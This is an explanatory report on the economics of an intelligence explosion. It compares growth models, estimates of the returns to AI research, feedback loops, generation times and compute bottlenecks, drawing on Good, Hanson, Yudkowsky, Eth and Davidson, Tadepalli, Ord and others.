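# The economics of an intelligence explosion: growth, firms, markets and the returns to AI development

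## What an intelligence explosion means to an economist

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in the capabilities of artificial intelligence, driven by AI's contribution to its own research. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a good enough AI system could do some of the designing. If the systems it helps build are even better at design, progress may speed up without anyone hiring more researchers or buying more chips. Whether that happens depends mainly on how quickly the easy discoveries run out and how well machines can substitute for researchers, and economists have long studied similar questions in other industries.

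### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, and guessed it would come in 1978.

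The famous version came three years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

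The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) and found that it rests on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails and a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine in the series is still smarter than its maker, as Good supposed. But the gains never compound to more than about 21 percent.

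I. J. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought this unlikely. But the absence of a ceiling does not guarantee an explosion, because growth can continue forever while slowing down. An economist would first ask whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which Good's argument does not address.

### A model in one line

The standard tool for that question comes from growth economics and was not developed with AI in mind. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a model in which research still produces growth but the long-run rate depends on how fast the population grows. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more researchers.

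At the core of the model is an idea production function, an equation for how much new technology comes out of a given research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI in the form dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β). Here A is the level of technology, L is the quantity of research labour, λ governs how much extra labour adds, and β governs how much harder research becomes as technology advances. Hold L fixed, choose units in which its contribution equals one, and write S for the level of AI software. What remains is

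dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent on the right can capture all the effects of today's software on the pace of research. Better AI raises the exponent by doing more of the research, while having already used up the easy ideas lowers it. β is then the net drag, which may be negative.

Start from S = 1 and take three values.

With β = −1, progress makes further progress easier on balance. The equation becomes dS/dt = S², with solution S = 1/(1−t). Software doubles by t = 1/2, again by t = 3/4 and again by t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before t = 1, where S becomes infinite.

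When β = 0, the help and the drag cancel, so dS/dt = S. The solution is S = e^t, which means S grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units of time.

With β = 1, the drag is strong enough that S improves at a constant speed, so S = 1 + t and the graph is a straight line. Successive doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time.

| Time | S when β = −1 | S when β = 0 | S when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
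| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.46 | 1.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.72 | 2 |
| 10 | no value | 22,026 | 11 |

These cases lead to very different outcomes, but they would be hard to tell apart in practice. For any nonzero β, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, 0 and −0.1, software reaches 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 after one unit of time, and ordinary measurement error would make those values hard to distinguish. After nine units, they are about 600, 8,100 and ten billion. A year or two of data on AI progress may therefore fit a coming explosion and a coming slowdown about equally well.

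Nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Chalmers notes that finite energy alone would rule it out, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the exponent may change, so an acceleration may turn out to be a spurt. Even a spurt could matter a great deal. On the curve for β = −1, software grows from 10 to 100 between t = 0.9 and t = 0.99, whatever happens afterwards.

Economists call the exponent in an equation like this one an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. When dS/dt = S², one percent more software raises the improvement per unit of time by about two percent, so the elasticity is 2. The dividing line is 1 because the growth rate is the improvement per unit of time divided by the level of software. If the level rises by one percent and the improvement by two, the growth rate goes up. If the improvement rises by only half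 a percent, the growth rate falls, even though each month brings more progress than the last.

Elasticities also multiply along a chain. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises an index of AI capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3 percent. The elasticity of research speed with respect to algorithm quality is then 0.6. Economists can therefore measure each link in the loop separately, although the full condition for acceleration includes other terms.

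### AI research as an industry

Economists can treat AI research as an industry, with inputs that a company buys and an output that can be measured. The usual output is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The compute needed to match its skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

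The inputs are human researchers, AI systems that do research work, and compute, which is computing work done on AI chips. Compute comes in three kinds. Training compute builds a model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly through training runs that never become a product. Inference compute runs finished models, both to answer customers and to do research inside the company. Final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

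Because these inputs have prices, we can estimate elasticities from a company's budget. A company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. If experimental compute takes 60 percent of the research budget, then 10 percent more compute should add about 6 percent to total research effort. These estimates will be wrong if managers misjudge how much their chips contribute.

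The comparison with ordinary industry is also imperfect because AI capability has no natural unit. Steel output can be weighed, but AI capability has only test scores, which researchers can rescale so that the same progress looks like a straight line or a steep curve. Chalmers argued that for almost any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring things that do have natural units, such as compute saved or dollars earned.

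### Three events that share a name

Writers on this subject often run together faster AI research, faster economic growth and singular growth.

AI research can speed up without necessarily continuing to accelerate. Suppose coding tools triple every laboratory's research output and then stop improving. Progress jumps to a higher pace, then either stays there or slows again as new ideas get harder to find. The common phrase "recursive self-improvement", which refers to AI systems helping to build better AI systems, covers both this case and the explosive one.

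AI research could speed up for some time without faster economic growth, which is a quicker rise in the total output of goods and services. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. A system that excels at optimising code, where a computer can check the result at once, may be much less useful for work whose success is hard to verify. Growth could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. In a review of the macroeconomic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all production work, including building more of themselves, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would hasten that change but might not bring it about alone. The two events reinforce each other, since a richer economy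 can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models that economic loop alongside the technological one.

An equation has singular growth if its solution reaches infinity at a finite date, as 1/(1−t) does at t = 1. Growth can accelerate for ever without being singular. For example, if dS/dt = S(1 + ln S), again starting from S = 1, the growth rate is e^t. This rate keeps rising, and software passes 190 million by t = 3, but it is finite at every date. With a constant elasticity above 1, growth is always both accelerating and singular, which is probably why people seldom distinguish the two.

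The term "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the weaker event "self-sustaining acceleration." Chalmers applies it to any chain of the kind Good described, whether or not it reaches infinity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concerns a narrower case, in which AI progress accelerates while computing power stays fixed. In this report, as defined at the outset, an intelligence explosion means that the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising because of what AI adds to AI research, without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Capabilities need not become infinite. A software intelligence explosion is the version that comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers both fixed.

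### Where the economics came from

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, analysed what it would take for a technology to make the whole economy grow explosively, using the supply and demand for investment capital. Technology creates projects, and investors decide how much return they need before they will fund them. In the slow mode of growth that the world knows, investors' impatience sets the rate of return, and a technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more profitable hardly changes overall growth. Growth enters a fast mode only if technology raises the return on the worst project that still gets funded, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson doubted that a single invention could do this, because inputs that improve slowly would hold back the rest. For example, nearly free electricity generation would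 change little in the short term, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Hanson thought that, on historical trends, the economy might drift into the fast mode in about a century and a half.

Ten years later Hanson suggested that a machine able to replace human labour might be broad enough. Labour enters into almost everything, and wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect nearly every project. His essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, is better known for its reading of history, which divides the human past into growth modes, each with a roughly steady doubling time. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming societies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. The switch to farming sped growth up some 250 times, and the switch to industry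 some 60 times. Hanson argued that if another switch of that size lies ahead, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month.

That forecast deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. The arithmetic is loose, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of about three weeks to three months. More seriously, the pattern rests on only two transitions, which would fit almost any rule. The jumps shrank from 250-fold to 60-fold, and if the next one shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 14-fold, giving a doubling time of roughly a year. The early figures are also crude, and they measure population while the later ones measure output. Hanson conceded that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but held that it would also be foolish to ignore them. The history does support the weaker claim that the world economy's growth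 rate has risen by large factors before.

Many cheap copies of human-level minds would be enough for Hanson's forecast, even if machines got no smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that this did not address Good's question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment": if an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms, how much more intelligence does it get back?

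Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads on average to k more. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and so do the AI's attempts to improve itself. If k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows in a controlled way, like the world economy. If k is far above 1, the pile explodes. Economists use a different threshold. A pile with any constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which is the case β = 0, but an intelligence explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise.

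Another of Yudkowsky's examples does have that feature. In it, human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then hand the work to researchers who run on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the total converges on 36 months. This is a stepwise version of the equation dS/dt = S². If the researchers speed up continuously instead of once per doubling, their speed becomes infinite after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the figure. He concluded only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can use the results to speed themselves up. The main question is whether chips would get harder to design as fast as the designers got quicker.

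Yudkowsky had to look to other fields for evidence, and what he found was mixed. In chess, exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains in playing strength. But better algorithms let a later program on an ordinary desktop processor outrate Deep Blue, the machine built to beat the world champion, by about 500 points with a fifth of the computation. Intel's spending on research grew exponentially, and its chips improved faster still. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers such cases, and that researchers should model the underlying causes instead of picking one historical curve. Hanson put more trust in the historical record, and the two also disagreed over whether a single project could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges.

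By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial and growing part of AI research, so economists had more to argue from than chess and microchips. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July. But they count the proportion of technical advances that AI produces among the biggest unknowns.

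## When AI research speeds itself up

In a March 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI systems could do every task in AI research and that the supply of chips stayed fixed, then asked what would happen next. Better algorithms would make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems would do more research and find still better algorithms. Progress speeds up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of its research.

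### If AI did all the research

Automation would greatly speed up research even without any feedback. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can later run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands for the models of early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. They also estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that it might double every month or two with that many copies doing research.

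The first automated researchers could still disappoint. If a system has to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink as running costs fall.

To see what the feedback adds, they imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers because ideas get harder to find. The table shows two cases, in which each doubling needs either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

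| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (3 times the last) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times the last) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Each doubling takes more research than the last, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, progress slows toward a stop. If it rises by half, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

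Economists summarise this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the table, r is about 0.63 when the paper count triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half. An r of 1 gives the exponential growth of the one-line model with β = 0, and an r of 0.5 gives the linear growth of β = 1.

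Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think the capacity of leading AI systems was already growing roughly that fast with the help of new chips. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole sequence would finish within three months if r never fell.

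Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how quickly some kind of software has improved with how quickly the human effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, many from the research group Epoch AI, and added two for hardware.

| Technology | Estimated returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
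| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware, long run | about 7 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on the image-recognition figure, whose uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4 is wide enough to allow either a fizzle or an explosion. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing the median algorithm's 28 percent yearly gain by the 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

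Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates of r. Fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 when the stock of chips is fixed, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly.

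This final range, from one half to 2, is centred proportionally on the threshold of 1, and each correction behind it is large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" under their assumptions. Their evidence makes it a serious possibility, but I don't think it shows which side of the threshold is more likely. They also point out that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.

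### Three links in the loop

Full automation has not happened, so Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that applies at any degree of automation. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that they want to forecast whether the rapid growth in capabilities of the past five years will speed up. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × ε × c > 1

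Here r is the returns to research, as before; ε is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent; and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

The product comes from adding up the ways in which today's algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. Let a be the elasticity of discovery with respect to existing algorithms when research effort stays the same, and λ the elasticity of discovery with respect to effort. Better algorithms also raise effort, with elasticity ε × c, so the total effect is a + λεc, and progress accelerates if this exceeds 1. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives [λ/(1 − a)] × ε × c > 1, and the term in brackets is r. (The division assumes that a is below 1, as it is in every industry that economists have studied closely.)

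Estimating r doesn't require measuring λ and a separately. If algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, the growth of research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of research, and r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. With both growing at the same rate, r equals 1.

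They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and treat each extra point as the same proportional step. On this scale, ε is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. An algorithm that halves the compute a model needs should raise the index as much as doubling the compute, so c is also 6.5. A different scale would change ε and c in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged.

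The condition becomes 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε must exceed about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of roughly 15 percent come close to doubling research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires when r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

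Cunningham and colleagues can offer only an average uplift per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, well short of 15 percent.

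The engineers probably overstated their uplift, and if it was only twofold, the figure drops to about 4 percent. But the figure is an average over 16 points, and recent gains may have been larger. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. The result depends just as much on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, from Epoch AI, in which all software methods together improve tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which reverses the result. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop falls short today, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

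Eth and Davidson imagined a world in which AI does all the research and better algorithms simply let the same chips run more copies. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then double research effort, so ε × c would equal 1 and only r would matter. Research is still short of that world. With the 9 percent figure, the same formula gives an ε × c of about 0.56, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half. Progress can still stay rapid, but only because companies keep adding chips and people.

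### Narrow gains and growth spurts

So far "capability" has been a single number, but the loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. The broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not appear in the condition for algorithmic acceleration.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving them by enough. Suppose the total elasticity in the loop is 1.2, so algorithmic progress is accelerating, but the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent that algorithms improve. The corresponding figure for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, their growth slows down even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

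This could happen if AI lacks the data to learn work that is harder to check than code. A laboratory might then announce one algorithmic record after another while its models become little more useful to a hospital or a building firm. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help everywhere.

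AI may also improve some parts of research more than others. Suppose a training process spends half its compute on a step AI can optimise and half on a step it cannot. If AI cuts the compute needed for the first step to a tenth, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Cutting it to a hundredth raises that to 1.98, and no further improvement to that step can take it past 2. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

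A low ceiling can have the same effect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of its theoretical speed, its speed can at most double. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as with code that serves finished models, and less in designing new model architectures, where a proper test may require a large training run. If so, the first strong acceleration that anyone observes could easily be a spurt.

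Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run models, so a laboratory can run more automated researchers on the same chips. This creates a second loop that adds to the first, and the two together might pass the threshold when neither would alone. METR's evidence suggests that the second loop is still weak. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, they found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

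### More tasks and cheaper work

Adding up research labour in this way assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

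Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, therefore divides research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces on them per unit of inference compute, the compute that runs the automated researchers. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

Efficiency alone does not sustain an explosion. If AI can do half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can replace another) is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, then even free and unlimited AI labour would raise total research capacity only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that do not improve come to dominate total cost.

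Capability alone fails because learning a new task does not give an AI system more chips, so a laboratory has to spread the same compute over more work. If its chips can do as much research as its staff, automating more tasks can at most double its research capacity. Efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers, so they play the role of population growth in ordinary growth models.

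An explosion in this model requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as a return to research above 1 for each. The slower kind sets the long-run pace.

The efficiency return is the easier one to calculate. Tadepalli pools four estimates of algorithmic progress at a fixed level of performance and gets a rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth in efficiency. Research staff has grown at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07. Apart from the emphasis on inference, this is the same quantity as Eth and Davidson's r.

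The capability return takes more steps to estimate because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate also depends on how working hours divide between short and long tasks. From the METR tasks that people have timed, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Software accounts for about 46 percent of the horizon's growth, and compute for the rest. Adjusting for how easily tasks substitute for one another gives a capability return of 3.45.

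To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions together | | | 49% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, but as Tadepalli stresses, this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, as it has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

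The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while learning everything else would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The rate is uncertain because the four estimates behind the pooled figure disagree. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, is 0.09. If the fourth is right, the efficiency return is about 0.1, which is too low for an explosion. The other three alone give a return of about 1.26.

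The capability return looks safer, but it is estimated from little data. Tadepalli fits the distribution of long tasks to the 15 timed tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour instead lowers the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which real research often lacks, so a longer time horizon may overstate how much research AI can take over.

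Tadepalli's model also leaves some things out in the other direction. It would treat an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue only as more efficient at an existing task. The model also never reaches full automation, so it cannot be used to study what happens afterwards.

### The time it takes to go round

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, questions the assumption in most of these models that research speeds up the moment software improves. In reality, a laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and often train that system for months before it can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

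If the level of software, S, starts at 1 and grows according to dS/dt = S², it reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvements instead arrive once per unit of time, with each generation adding S² to S, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million. Growth keeps accelerating, but software has only doubled by t = 1 and is still finite at every later date. Software stays finite under any rule that makes each improvement finite, as long as the generation time stays above some positive minimum, because only finitely many improvements can then happen before a given date.

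Singular growth needs infinitely many trips round the loop in a finite time. Ord proves that, in this stepwise setting, growth is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition, since they sum to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. If the first condition holds, a fixed addition each generation is enough for singular growth, but if it fails, no size of improvement can compensate.

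Growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity is a rare exception in the continuous equations, but Ord argues that it becomes the default once feedback takes time. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it could still stay finite at every date, though many readers of the economic models would infer a finite-time singularity.

A minimum generation time would also make an explosion settle into steady exponential growth after its initial acceleration. Suppose the first loop takes six months and each later one is 10 percent shorter. With no minimum, infinitely many loops would fit into five years. But if no loop can take less than a week, the shortening ends after about 31 loops, a little under five years in. If each loop still improves capability by 10 percent, capability then grows exponentially, about 140-fold a year. Ord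 finds a path of this kind plausible, with growth at human speed, then an acceleration as machines take over, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau when the technology reaches its limits.

Eth and Davidson had considered training time and were less worried about it. They suggested that a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could be split between cutting training time to a third and training a model with ten times the effective compute. They expect retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent it. Ord agrees that laboratories can shorten the loop a good deal but doubts that they can do so without limit. The two views are compatible if an intelligence explosion means accelerating progress. Slower growth might not be comfortable either, since a constant tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

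Ord also concludes that an elasticity measured today, whether above or below 1, cannot settle whether growth will become singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord would still count such measurements as evidence, but would add direct reports of generation times from the laboratories.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. An infinite time horizon would not mean the model was infinitely intelligent, or even as good as people at work the test leaves out.

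### What separates the models

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that a software intelligence explosion is possible. All the models here allow for one, under closely related conditions. Cunningham and colleagues' condition reduces to r > 1 when AI does all the research by running more copies. Tadepalli's reduces to the same condition when capability is improving fast enough. The central estimates are also close. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2, Cunningham and colleagues give 1, and Tadepalli gives 1.07. However, all three draw on the same Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

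These studies reach different conclusions largely because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at today's level of automation, and tentatively answer no. Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends in efficiency and capability continued, and finds about even odds across the simulations. Both can be right because AI's share of research is still rising. Eth and Davidson start from the point where that share reaches 100 percent.

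A deeper disagreement is over what has driven progress so far. Tadepalli's central estimate divides algorithmic progress by the growth in research staff. Cunningham and colleagues also include the growth in chips for experiments, which has been faster. Counting those chips would raise Tadepalli's growth rate for research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. On that accounting, progress at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would slow down, however many research tasks its models could do.

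## Limits on the loop, and what the laboratories' numbers show

A laboratory can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow, but each copy also needs chips to test its ideas. If ideas are worth little until they are tested, a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back a software intelligence explosion. Economists have studied this limit more closely than any other, and their evidence is still mixed.

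### Chips for experiments

The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains that researchers can get around a shortage of chips by choosing better ideas and designing smaller experiments if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if it is below 1.

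Suppose labour and compute matter equally and both start at 1. If labour then grew while compute stayed fixed, total research effort would change as follows.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, multiplying labour by ten thousand only doubles research effort. An explosion would then require each advance to make further advances so much easier that human researchers could have set one off without AI, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

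To estimate σ, they examined how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2. From 27 yearly observations they estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

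A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a laboratory that trains bigger models may also need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ, measuring compute by the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run instead of by raw computing operations. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

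The same spending data can suggest that compute substitutes for researchers or that it doesn't, depending on how the price of compute is measured. Wages took a falling share of spending throughout. Raw compute was getting cheaper, so laboratories seem to have been switching to the cheaper input. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. On that measure, laboratories were spending a growing share on the input whose price was rising faster, presumably because they could not do without it.

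The data are not enough to determine which unit is right. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited earlier in this report, in which final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, implies a ratio of nine to one. If the ratio is wrong but constant, the estimates are unaffected, because the regression absorbs the error. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be very wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu used a different pricing method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

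The best reply to the compute objection is that AI could learn more from each small experiment. Laboratories already extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but assume that AI is no better at it than people are. If automated researchers could learn as much from a run one thousandth of frontier size as people now learn from a run one hundredth of frontier size, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves the question open, because small experiments may become less informative as the gap in size between them and frontier runs grows.

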